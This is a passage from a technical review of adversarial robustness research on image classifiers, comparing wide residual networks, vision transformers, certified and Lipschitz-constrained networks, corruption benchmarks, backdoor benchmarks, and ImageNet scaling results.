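| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 51.66% | 25.26% |
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.3 | 47.48% | 23.69% |
| RACL | 32.5 | 51.37% | 25.65% |
| AdvRush | 32.6 | 52.90% | 25.27% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 | 54.42% | 26.75% |

Only AdvRush, whose search favours networks with a smooth loss around each image, clearly beat WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, and it had no lead on CIFAR-100. Automated searches of this kind usually leave depth, width and activation functions to the researcher, and they take a lot of compute when every candidate needs adversarial training. They also give little insight into why a design works. The designs they produced were weaker than one built from separate experiments on each component, though this doesn't show that automated search is a poor method in general.

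### Components that disrupt the attack

An architectural change can raise measured robustness without making the network harder to fool. This happens when a component makes the gradient zero or misleading, much as very large class scores do for PGD with the cross-entropy loss.

Three components on the RobustBench leaderboard illustrate the problem:

- **k-winners-take-all** replaces the activation function. It keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change in the image can alter which values survive, so the output jumps and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to nearby points.
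- **A neural-ODE block** computes its output by solving a differential equation numerically. Its designers chose an equation whose solutions settle at stable points, so that small disturbances die out. The gradient can fade in the same process.
- **MeanSparse** replaces values close to a channel's average with the average itself. Small variations then have no effect on the output, and the gradient through those values is zero.

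The next table compares robust accuracy under AutoAttack with the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has produced. The last column gives the result for the same network without the new component. The CIFAR-100 figures come from a separate RobustBench table.

| Model | AutoAttack | Strongest known attack | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, DenseNet-121 | 18.50% | 7.40% | – |
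| Neural-ODE block, WRN-70-16 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| MeanSparse, WRN-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, Peng's WRN-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse, WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |

Under AutoAttack, the neural-ODE block and MeanSparse seemed to add between 1.0 and 4.7 points. Under the stronger attacks, all four modified networks scored below the originals. This removes the evidence that the components help, but it does not prove that they cause harm, because the originals were not tested against the same additional attacks.

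Evaluators adapted each stronger attack to the component it targeted. They tested the neural-ODE model on adversarial images created on the original WRN-70-16. For MeanSparse, they used the real operation to compute the output and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. For k-winners-take-all, they restarted Square Attack, which needs no gradients, 30 times. Another evaluation reduced the accuracy of a different k-winners-take-all model, an adversarially trained ResNet-18, to 0.16%.

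AutoAttack includes Square Attack partly to catch such cases, but a random search with limited queries is often too weak to replace a working gradient attack. RobustBench marks the AutoAttack results of the k-winners-take-all and neural-ODE models as potentially unreliable, but not those of the MeanSparse models. Automatic warnings are therefore not enough, and anyone who proposes a new component needs to work out how it changes the gradient and design an attack that gets around that change.

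Weak attacks can also overstate the robustness of ordinary networks. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 with MART that scored 71.08% under 20 steps of PGD but only 60.63% under stronger attacks. Peng's modified WRN-70-16, trained with 50 million synthetic images, beat the standard one by 1.39 points under PGD but only 0.38 under AutoAttack. Huang's block comparison used only PGD and C&W, so it may overstate gains too. But RobustResNet-A4, which uses the new block, beat WRN-70-16 by 3.48 points under PGD and 3.49 under AutoAttack, so its advantage is probably not due to a weak attack.

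## Are wide residual networks better than transformers on small images?

A vision transformer has reached 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 73.71% for WRN-94-16, the best plain wide residual network. Most of its lead over earlier networks came from longer training, and the two designs are within about a point of each other at equal training compute. The transformer also relied on 50 million synthetic images and a different optimiser. Transformers do much worse when trained on only the original 50,000 images with settings chosen for residual networks.

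### Patches and attention

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, which also encodes the patch's position. ViT-B/2, a base-sized transformer with patches of 2 by 2 pixels, makes 256 tokens from a CIFAR image. In each layer, attention gives token $i$ a weighted average of information from all the tokens:

$$\sum_j a_{ij}v_j, \qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_l e^{q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}}}.$$

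A transformer uses learned matrices to compute the vectors $q$, $k$ and $v$, each of length $d$, from the tokens, so it learns which patches should influence each other. A convolution combines only neighbouring positions and uses the same filters everywhere, which suits photographs because nearby pixels usually belong together and an object can appear anywhere. A transformer has to learn these regularities from its training images, and with few images it tends to overfit.

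### XCiT

Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, tried to use ImageNet to solve the data problem. They adversarially trained XCiT, a transformer whose attention compares channels instead of patches, on ImageNet. They then reduced the step size of its first convolutions to suit small images and trained it for 20 more epochs on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. The table includes an older WRN-28-10 that another group had first trained on a shrunken version of ImageNet.

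| Network | Earlier training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | None | 82.84% | 39.49% |
| XCiT-S12 | None, but synthetic images added | 80.01% | 47.88% |
| XCiT-S12 | ImageNet | 90.06% | 56.14% |
| XCiT-M12 | ImageNet | 91.30% | 57.27% |
| XCiT-L12 | ImageNet | 91.73% | 57.58% |
| WRN-28-10 | Shrunken ImageNet | 87.11% | 54.92% |

ImageNet training raised XCiT-S12's score by almost 17 points. This put the 26-million-parameter transformer 1.2 points ahead of the larger WRN-28-10, although the residual network's training recipe was three years older. But other wide residual networks had already passed 66% by training on additional photographs or synthetic images that resembled CIFAR-10, so XCiT remained behind them.

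The gap was smaller on CIFAR-100, where XCiT-L12 reached 35.08%. In the April 2026 copy of the RobustBench table, XCiT-L12 is slightly ahead of a WRN-70-16 trained with one million synthetic images (34.64%).

### ViT-B/2 and ViT-L/2

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that studied width, used synthetic images instead of ImageNet in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained ViT-B/2 (85 million parameters) and ViT-L/2 (302 million). They followed the recipe Wang and colleagues had used for WRN-70-16, with the same 50 million synthetic images, ten-step TRADES, weight averaging and four synthetic images for every original one.

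They made three main changes for the transformers:

- They replaced stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual optimiser for residual networks, with Lion, which uses only the sign of an averaged gradient and so moves every weight by the same amount.
- They lowered the TRADES penalty weight β from 5 to 3 on CIFAR-10.
- They raised label smoothing from 0.1 to 0.4. Label smoothing moves part of the target probability from the correct class to the other classes.

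The fairest comparison is between ViT-B/2 and WRN-70-16 after 2,000 epochs each. ViT-B/2 has about a third of the parameters.

| Test | Clean, WRN-70-16 | Clean, ViT-B/2 | Robust, WRN-70-16 | Robust, ViT-B/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 93.25% | 94.35% | 70.69% | 71.31% |
| CIFAR-10, l-2 | 95.54% | 96.53% | 84.86% | 85.40% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 75.22% | 77.92% | 42.67% | 42.74% |

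ViT-B/2 has higher clean accuracy in all three tests, but its lead in robust accuracy is small. The two networks are practically equal on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the lead of 0.62 points is not much larger than the half-point standard error of a single result, and each result comes from one reported run.

Some of the CIFAR-10 lead also comes from tuning. With the β and label smoothing that Wang and colleagues had used, ViT-B/2 reached 93.03% clean and 71.07% robust accuracy, 0.22 points behind WRN-70-16 in clean accuracy and 0.38 points ahead in robust accuracy. Its clean advantage therefore depends on the lower β, which it could use without losing robustness. Wu and colleagues appear to have chosen β using results on the test images, which slightly favours their network.

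Wu and colleagues also compared heat maps of the image regions that most influence each network. The transformer's maps covered whole objects, while the residual network's concentrated on the centre. A few heat maps can't establish the paper's conclusion that only the transformer had really learned what the images show, and a network that used only the centre of an object could still be robust.

### Longer training

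The headline result of 74.97% comes from ViT-L/2 after 10,000 epochs. (One table in the paper gives 74.94%.) It is 4.28 points above WRN-70-16, and the intermediate results show where the difference comes from:

- switching from WRN-70-16 to ViT-B/2 added 0.62 points;
- switching from ViT-B/2 to ViT-L/2 added 0.86;
- training ViT-L/2 for 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000 added 2.80.

Almost two thirds of the improvement thus came from longer training. Wu and colleagues did not train a WRN-70-16 for 10,000 epochs, so they could not show whether it would have improved as much. The scaling formula of Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that it might have. Five times as many training samples should lower its loss by about 0.033, which corresponds to a gain of about 2.5 points. But the formula assumes that every training image is new, whereas ViT-L/2 was trained on each synthetic image about eight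 times.

### The comparison with WRN-94-16

Wu and colleagues left WRN-94-16 out of their main results table and discussed it separately. Their reasons were that Bartoldson and colleagues had tested only one setting on CIFAR-10, had not released their images when the paper was submitted, and had improved the data instead of the network. There they argue that ViT-L/2 beat WRN-94-16 by 1.26 points despite having fewer parameters and fewer, poorer synthetic images.

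The point about the number of images is correct, since ViT-L/2 had 50 million different synthetic images and WRN-94-16 had 300 million. The difference in quality is smaller than Wu and colleagues suggest. They give the FID of the WRN-94-16 images as 1.65, compared with 1.82 for their own. But only about 30% of the WRN-94-16 images came from the generator with that FID. Another 30% came from the type of generator that Wu and colleagues used, and the rest had an FID of 1.76.

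ViT-L/2 has fewer parameters than WRN-94-16 (302 million against 366 million) but needs more multiplications (81 billion against 53 billion). It applies nearly every weight to each of its 257 tokens (256 patches and a class token), while WRN-94-16 applies each weight at about 145 positions on average. The ViT-L/2 count also includes the multiplications between tokens in attention. Wu and colleagues' figure of 21.85 billion for ViT-B/2 appears to leave these out, and including them gives about 23 billion.

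Estimating training compute also requires the number of samples. Wu and colleagues do not define an epoch, but they report a speed of 3.18 steps per second, with 1,024 images per step. At that speed, training ViT-L/2 on their large group of Google processors would take about 43 hours if an epoch is 50,000 images, as in Wang and colleagues' paper, and almost five years if it is a pass through all 50 million synthetic images. An epoch is therefore 50,000 images, and ViT-L/2 trained on 500 million samples, the same number as WRN-94-16.

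The next table follows Bartoldson and colleagues in counting each training step as 27 forward passes.

| Network | Multiplications per image (billions) | Training samples (millions) | Training compute (10²⁰ FLOPs) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 23 | 100 | 1.2 | 71.31% |
| WRN-70-16 | 39 | 100 | 2.1 | 70.69% |
| WRN-82-8 | 12 | 338 | 2.1 | 71.59% |
| ViT-B/2 | 23 | 300 | 3.7 | 72.52% |
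| ViT-L/2 | 81 | 100 | 4.4 | 72.17% |
| WRN-94-16 | 53 | 500 | 14 | 73.71% |
| ViT-L/2 | 81 | 500 | 22 | 74.97% |

ViT-L/2 took about one and a half times as much compute to train as WRN-94-16, which could account for roughly half a point of its lead. To adjust for compute, we can draw a line through the results for WRN-82-8 and WRN-94-16, with compute on a logarithmic scale. In the order of the table, the four transformer results lie 0.3 points above the line, 0.3 above, 0.2 below and 0.8 above. This comparison is crude because the line rests on only two networks, but it suggests that transformers have a small advantage at best. Their advantage might be larger if all the networks had the same training images, because those two residual networks had better ones.

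WRN-82-8 also weakens the argument about parameters. It has 79 million parameters, slightly fewer than ViT-B/2, and needs half as much computation to classify an image. Someone who wants a small robust classifier therefore has no clear reason to prefer the transformer. However, ViT-B/2 reached nearly the same robust accuracy with about 40% less training compute.

### Later experiments

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, provide a partial replication. They trained ViT-B/2 for 500 epochs with 20 million synthetic images and got 66.41% robust accuracy. WRN-28-10 had reached 67.31% after 2,400 epochs with the same number of synthetic images. The two models used almost the same total training compute, because ViT-B/2 needs more than four times as much computation per image.

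At this smaller budget, the residual network is ahead by 0.9 points. ViT-B/2 was probably far from fully trained, since it processed only 25 million samples, compared with 120 million for WRN-28-10. A smaller transformer might have done better at this budget.

The study mainly tested an additional loss that makes the classifier's internal features resemble those of the diffusion model that produced the synthetic images. With this loss, ViT-B/2 averaged 72.03% over three runs of 2,000 epochs with 50 million images. Huang and colleagues compared this with the published 71.31% rather than retraining the network without the loss. Their result still shows that another group could train a ViT-B/2 to this level.

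They also report that the published ViT-B/2, which had trained only on l-infinity attacks, reached 72.00% accuracy under an l-2 attack with a budget of 0.5, compared with 69.78% for WRN-70-16. This lead of 2.2 points is much larger than the ViT's lead under the l-infinity attack.

On CIFAR-100 with one million synthetic images, ViT-B/2 reached 36.52% and WRN-28-10 reached 35.72%. This shows that a transformer can do well on CIFAR-100 without 50 million images, but not that its design is better, because ViT-B/2 is much larger.

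Huang and colleagues also tested a third kind of network, the encoder of the diffusion model, a convolutional U-Net already trained to generate CIFAR-10 images. After adversarial training without synthetic images, it reached 55.76% robust accuracy, slightly more than the 55.27% of a WRN-34-10. With the additional loss, WRN-34-10 reached 57.71% and took less time per epoch than the U-Net.

The April 2026 copy of RobustBench did not list the transformers of Wu and colleagues, so its maintainers had not confirmed the 74.97% result. There is no particular reason to think AutoAttack fails on transformers. When Debenedetti and colleagues tested XCiT-S12 on 5,000 ImageNet images, 2,345 withstood AutoAttack's first two gradient attacks. FAB then fooled the model on one of these, and the gradient-free Square Attack fooled it on none.

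### Settings chosen for another architecture

The choice of optimiser made the largest difference in Wu and colleagues' experiments. ViT-B/2 reached only 75.06% clean accuracy when trained with SGD and Wang and colleagues' learning rate, compared with 94.35% with Lion. They did not report robust accuracy for the SGD run. WRN-28-10's robust accuracy hardly changed, at 67.31% with SGD and 67.42% with Lion.

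These controls make it unlikely that Lion alone explains the transformer's lead, but they do not prove that SGD is unsuitable for transformers, because the two tests were not done with equal care. Lion was unstable on WRN-28-10 at first, so Wu and colleagues halved its learning rate and doubled the weight decay, but they describe no such adjustment for ViT-B/2 with SGD.

The best penalty weight, β, also differed. According to Wu and colleagues, wide residual networks are most robust at β = 5 with this recipe, but ViT-B/2 did best at β = 3.

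| β | Robust accuracy, ViT-B/2 | Clean accuracy, ViT-B/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.22% | 95.21% |
| 3 | 71.31% | 94.35% |
| 4 | 71.06% | 94.07% |
| 5 | 70.98% | 93.39% |
| 6 | 70.69% | 93.07% |

Keeping β at 5 would have lowered ViT-B/2's robust accuracy by only 0.33 points but its clean accuracy by almost a full point. Once label smoothing was used, its strength mattered little. Robust accuracy was 70.52% without smoothing and between 70.88% and 71.07% at every value from 0.1 to 0.4. Strong smoothing does make wide residual networks less robust.

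The share of synthetic images in each batch had a far greater effect. In a series of 1,000-epoch runs, ViT-B/2 reached 56.85% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD without synthetic images, 73.52% when they made up 80% of the batch, and 73.77% at 90%. Clean accuracy without synthetic images was only 77.16%. Training on the original images alone clearly puts transformers at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues had found 80% best for residual networks, and the difference between 80% and 90% is too small to show that transformers need a different ratio.

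Debenedetti and colleagues had already seen a similar problem with XCiT. Ordinary transformer training uses heavy data augmentation, such as blending two images or erasing part of one, to make up for a lack of data. Adversarial training worked better with light augmentation, stronger weight decay and an attack budget that rose gradually over the first epochs. Using this recipe instead of the ordinary one for the ImageNet training raised XCiT-S12's later robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 54.37% to 56.14%.

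A theoretical result suggests why the gradual budget may help. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified transformer on artificial images in which one patch shows the class and the others contain noise. Under small attacks, attention learns to favour the informative patch. Moderate attacks cancel the training signal for this, so the attention weights stay almost uniform and the transformer behaves like a linear model. A budget that starts near zero might let attention develop before the attacks become strong enough to prevent it, although neither study tested this explanation.

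Transformers may have an advantage in single-step adversarial training. *SORA* (2026), a study of fast adversarial training, notes that most earlier work on it used residual networks. Its experiments with ViT-Small on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 agree with earlier evidence that transformers are less prone to catastrophic overfitting. A method designed to prevent this failure could therefore look valuable on a PreActResNet-18 but add little to a transformer.

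By contrast, Huang and colleagues' additional loss helped the transformer more than the residual network. It raised the robust accuracy of ViT-B/2 by 1.27 points and that of WRN-28-10 by 0.55 at nearly equal compute, which reduced the residual network's lead from 0.90 to 0.18 points. Huang and colleagues had chosen the weight of this loss on a WRN-28-10 with CIFAR-100 and kept it for the transformer, so a weight tuned on ViT-B/2 might have closed the gap.

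## Do studies of corruptions, guarantees and poisoned data use the same networks?

Other kinds of robustness research mostly use different networks. Studies of noisy or blurred images often use smaller residual networks such as WRN-40-2. Studies that prove robustness use either shallow networks without shortcut connections or networks built to make the proof easy. The proof methods may not work on a large network, even when researchers have enough compute to train one. Studies of poisoned training data have to train hundreds of networks, which favours small ones.

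### Common corruptions

A common corruption is damage to an image, such as camera noise, blur or snow, that nobody designed to fool the classifier. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the usual tests. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, each at five levels of severity, to the ImageNet validation images. CIFAR-10-C does the same to the CIFAR-10 test images. Networks should not train on these corruptions, because the tests measure how well they cope with unfamiliar ones. The score is an average over all the corruptions, whereas robust accuracy depends on the worst change an attacker can find for each image.

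On CIFAR-10-C, researchers simply average the error rates. On ImageNet-C, they first divide a network's error on corruption $c$ by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, so that the hardest corruptions don't dominate:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

Here $E_{s,c}$ is the error at severity $s$. The average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error (mCE), which is 100% for AlexNet.

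*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) used WRN-40-2 as one of four CIFAR networks. The method passes each training image through several random chains of simple operations, such as rotation, and blends the results with the original. An additional loss penalises the network if its predictions differ between the original and two such blends. The table shows average error on CIFAR-10-C.

| Network | Standard training | Adversarial training | AugMix |
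|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 30.8% | 28.1% | 15.0% |
| DenseNet | 30.7% | 27.6% | 12.7% |
| WRN-40-2 | 26.9% | 26.2% | 11.2% |
| ResNeXt-29 | 27.5% | 27.0% | 10.9% |

AugMix lowered the error by 16 to 18 points on every network, while the networks' errors differ by only about four points. WRN-40-2 has 2.2 million parameters, a sixteenth as many as WRN-28-10. Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain why they chose it, but AugMix probably needs less capacity than adversarial training because it adds variety to ordinary training and does not have to fit worst-case images. *StackMix* (2020) later used WRN-40-2 to compare directly with AugMix. Researchers therefore seem to keep using WRN-40-2 so that their results are comparable, as they do with WRN-34-10 in adversarial training.

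ResNet-50 is the usual choice on ImageNet, with 8 of the 12 entries in the table of corruption results that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software. In their CIFAR-10-C table, a ResNet-18 reaches 89.60% accuracy, ahead of two adversarially trained WRN-70-16s (88.23% and 82.82%). A small network can therefore compete for the top places, but the training methods differ, so these results don't show that small networks are better.

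When only the size changes, larger networks do better. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative mCE, which measures only how much the error rises from clean to corrupted images.

| Networks | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 → ResNet-50 | 30.2% → 23.9% | 84.7% → 76.7% | – |
| DenseNet-121 → DenseNet-161 | 25.6% → 22.9% | 73.4% → 66.4% | 92.8% → 84.6% |
| ResNeXt-50 → ResNeXt-101 | 22.9% → 21.0% | 68.2% → 62.2% | 88.6% → 80.1% |

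The larger DenseNet and ResNeXt also lose less accuracy when the images are corrupted, so their advantage comes only partly from better clean accuracy. But ResNet-50, which is newer and more accurate than AlexNet, loses slightly more accuracy under corruption than AlexNet does, with a relative mCE of 105.0%.

*CNS-Bench* (2025) gives a reason for caution about linking size to robustness. On generated images with gradually changing conditions, larger models from one transformer family lost less accuracy. But after controlling for clean accuracy, size correlated negatively with accuracy on the changed images (−0.36).

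### Interval bounds

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a proof that no change within the budget alters the answer. Exact proofs can take time that grows exponentially with network size, as De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, points out. Most methods therefore calculate cheaper, looser bounds. The cheapest is interval bound propagation, which follows a range of possible values through the network:

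1. Each pixel value starts as an interval with centre $x$ and radius $\varepsilon$.
2. A layer with weights $W$ and shift $b$ moves the centres to $Wx+b$ and changes the radii from $\delta$ to $|W|\delta$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights.
3. ReLU sets any negative end of an interval to zero.
4. If the correct class still has the highest score for every combination of values in the final intervals, the image is certified.

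The intervals become too wide because the method does not track how values are related. Suppose two units always have the same value, somewhere between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method treats the units as independent and returns the interval from −2 to 2. The layer after that starts from this interval and adds its own error.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measured the loss of precision as tightness, the radius of the smallest correct interval divided by the calculated radius. For two linear layers with random Gaussian weights and $d$ units between them, it is about

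$$\tau(d) \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2d}},$$

or 0.056 for 500 units. For $L$ layers of at least this width, tightness is at most $\tau(d)^{\lfloor L/2\rfloor}$. With six layers the intervals are already more than 5,000 times too wide, and with 34 layers the factor exceeds $10^{21}$. Doubling the width of the six-layer network multiplies the limit on tightness by 0.35, while adding two layers multiplies it by 0.056. Depth therefore does far more damage than width.

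Training on the interval bounds can fix most of this, but it restricts the weights severely, because the bounds are exact only if positive and negative contributions never cancel. In a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, interval training gave a tightness of 0.977 and a clean accuracy of 42.2%, while PGD training gave a tightness of 0.007 and a clean accuracy of 69.3%.

Mao and colleagues also trained networks with 3 to 13 layers at a budget of 2/255. Certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and then fell, although deeper networks should fit the training images better. Widening the seven-layer network, up to 16 times its original width, kept improving the fit, with diminishing returns. The peak at seven layers agrees with the usual choice in the field, a plain seven-layer network called CNN7. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for certified training, uses CNN7 because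 earlier work had found it better in every setting.

Wider networks do only slightly better on test images. The next table compares CNN7 with a version twice as wide on CIFAR-10. During training, SABR calculates intervals for only a small part of the allowed changes, and a more precise method then provides the proof.

| Budget | Training | Certified, CNN7 | Certified, twice as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
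| 2/255 | Intervals | 55.85% | 56.18% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 62.84% | 63.28% |
| 8/255 | Intervals | 34.17% | 33.98% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 34.12% | 34.95% |

RobustBench lists one certified model in its main CIFAR-10 table, a five-layer convolutional network from 2020. It has 44.73% clean accuracy, 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 32.24% provable accuracy. Its true robust accuracy lies between the last two figures, which differ by only 0.4 points. The best WRN-28-10 reaches more than twice that accuracy under AutoAttack, but without a proof.

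Recent progress has come mainly from better loss functions. The leading methods combine interval bounds with adversarial attacks in training. De Palma improved several of them by also training the network to match the internal features of an adversarially trained teacher. The teacher had the same architecture, so the gain did not come from using a larger network.

Residual networks can be certified this way. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) trains a ResNet-18 with CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with a tighter kind of bound.

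### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of depth because it never calculates bounds inside the network. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least $p$ under Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, no change with an l-2 size below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter it, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The formula holds for any classifier, so researchers can use ordinary residual networks. They only need to train the network to be accurate on noisy images.

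*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses a ResNet-18 for this method as well, with $\sigma=0.25$, so certifying a radius of 0.25 requires $p\ge0.84$. For each image, the study uses 100 noisy copies to choose the class and 10,000 more to estimate $p$, with at most a 0.1% chance of overestimating it. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the certified radius is only about 0.8. Each additional layer has to run 10,100 times per image, which is a practical reason to limit network size even though the proof doesn't require it.

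### Lipschitz-constrained networks

A third approach bases the proof on the network's Lipschitz constant. If the sign of a two-class network's output $f(x)$ gives the class, and the network's Lipschitz constant is at most $K$, then changing the input by an l-2 distance of less than $|f(x)|/K$ cannot change the predicted class.

The usual upper bound on $K$ is a product over all the layers, and in ordinary networks it is far too large to be useful. Orthogonal matrices preserve lengths, so they keep the product at 1 however many layers there are. Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training used to take a lot of computation, and most certified networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) explains that standard attention is also unsuitable because it has no Lipschitz bound.

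Larger networks did not reliably help at first. In *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023), a network with about 39 million parameters beat one with 1.1 billion on Tiny-ImageNet, though the two used different kinds of layers.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) made much larger networks practical by updating the orthogonal matrices directly. It keeps the layout of LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz-constrained residual network, but replaces its blocks with ones that have no convolutions or shortcuts. The paper proves that a convolution on a single channel preserves lengths only if its filter has exactly one non-zero value, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter just shifts the image, so the network shifts some channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

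The table gives their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three l-2 budgets.

| Parameters (millions) | Synthetic images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without synthetic images, the larger network was worse at the two larger budgets, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Adding the images made it better than the smaller network at all three. Network size and data interact similarly in adversarial training. The largest of these budgets, about 0.42, is still below the customary 0.5, at which the best WRN-70-16 reaches about 85% accuracy under AutoAttack, but without a guarantee.

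On ImageNet, doubling the network from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy from 40.3% to 41.2% at a perturbation budget of 36/255, and from 21.1% to 22.4% at a budget of 1. Larger networks now help, but BRONet, an earlier network with 86 million parameters, came within half a point of the two-billion-parameter network at 36/255, reaching 40.7% with synthetic images as extra training data.

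Hu and colleagues also compared one-billion-parameter networks of different shapes on 400 ImageNet classes. Certified accuracy at a budget of 1 was 28.6% with 8 layers, 30.0% with 32 and 28.9% with 128. The apparent optimum of 32 layers is uncertain because the paper also reports 26.8% for a network with the same depth and width as the 128-layer one. The two results for that shape differ by 2.1 percentage points, more than the 1.4-point range across the three shapes.

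### Backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a network during training. In a simple attack, the attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained network classifies normal images correctly but predicts the chosen class whenever the trigger appears. Because the attack works through the training data, the attacker doesn't need to optimise a perturbation for the test image.

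*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 attacks against 16 defences, using four network architectures, four datasets and five shares of poisoned images, for a total of 11,492 evaluations. Covering every combination of attack, architecture, dataset and share would require training 960 poisoned networks before testing any defence. That favours small networks, and PreActResNet-18 is probably the most common choice. Planting a backdoor also doesn't seem to require a large network. Anti-backdoor learning, one of the tested defences, relies on the observation that networks fit poisoned images faster than clean ones.

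Wu and colleagues treat architecture as a variable that can change how a backdoored network behaves, and they criticise earlier evaluations for using too few models and datasets. Some defences are clearly linked to architecture. Fine-pruning, for example, removes the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor, so its success may depend on how a network spreads the backdoor across its neurons. A defence tested only on PreActResNet-18 might therefore fail on a transformer, even if network size has little effect on the attack.

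### Rules that don't carry over

Huang's deep, narrow A1 network is more robust than WRN-28-10 under adversarial training. Making a network deeper and narrower would probably be harmful when training with interval bounds, because accuracy there peaked at seven layers and adding width was a safer way to increase capacity than adding depth.

Rules about components can also fail to carry over from one kind of robustness to another. Batch normalisation lowered the mCE of a VGG-19 from 88.9% to 81.6% in Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, but Galloway and colleagues found that it made ordinarily trained networks easier to attack. Researchers therefore need to retest rules about width, depth or block design from adversarial training before applying them to corruptions, certification or backdoors.

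## Which findings from CIFAR-10 hold on ImageNet?

Most of the main CIFAR-10 findings also hold on ImageNet, where larger networks, smooth activations and deeper layouts all seem to help more. The main exception is the choice of network. Wide residual networks perform far worse than transformers and ConvNeXt, a residual network redesigned to resemble a transformer. However, the leading networks also had much better training, so their architecture explains only part of the gap.

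### Why the scores are not comparable

A 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image has 150,528 values, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes instead of ten and about 26 times as many training images. The usual perturbation budget is 4/255 instead of 8/255, and most of the networks have four stages instead of three.

Some of these differences raise robust accuracy and others lower it. Halving the budget weakens the attack, but the attack can also change 49 times as many values. The largest allowed change on ImageNet therefore has an l-2 length of

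$$\frac{4}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 6.1,$$

compared with about 1.7 on CIFAR-10. More classes give the attack more wrong answers to aim for, while more training images help the network.

Peng and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on all three datasets with plain adversarial training and tested it with AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 84.05% | 49.97% |
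| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 55.86% | 23.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 63.87% | 34.96% |

Robust accuracy was 11 points higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, although ImageNet has ten times as many classes. Much of this gap probably comes from the smaller perturbation budget used on ImageNet. When Peng and colleagues raised that budget to 8/255, accuracy under 100 steps of PGD fell from 38.96% to 15.83%. Checking whether the same change to a network helps on ImageNet is therefore a more useful test of a CIFAR-10 finding than comparing scores.

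### Network size

Larger networks are more robust on ImageNet too. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) increased the depth of a residual network from 152 to 638 layers and raised robust accuracy from 42.2% to 46.7%. Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy with adversarial training, but only 0.5 points of clean accuracy with ordinary training. These scores are not comparable with the usual ImageNet results, because Xie and Yuille used a perturbation budget of 16/255 and an attack that had to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class.

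Larger models were also more robust in ImageNet experiments with perturbations of up to 4/255. In Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, increasing the size of a ConvNeXt from 29 to 89 million parameters raised AutoAttack accuracy from 47.5% to 54.4% with 50 epochs of training.

Increasing network size seems to help much more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 without extra images. With plain adversarial training, Peng and colleagues gained 7.0 points on ImageNet by moving from ResNet-50 to WRN-101-2, which has about five times as many parameters. On CIFAR-10, they gained only 1.7 points by moving from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, which has seven times as many.

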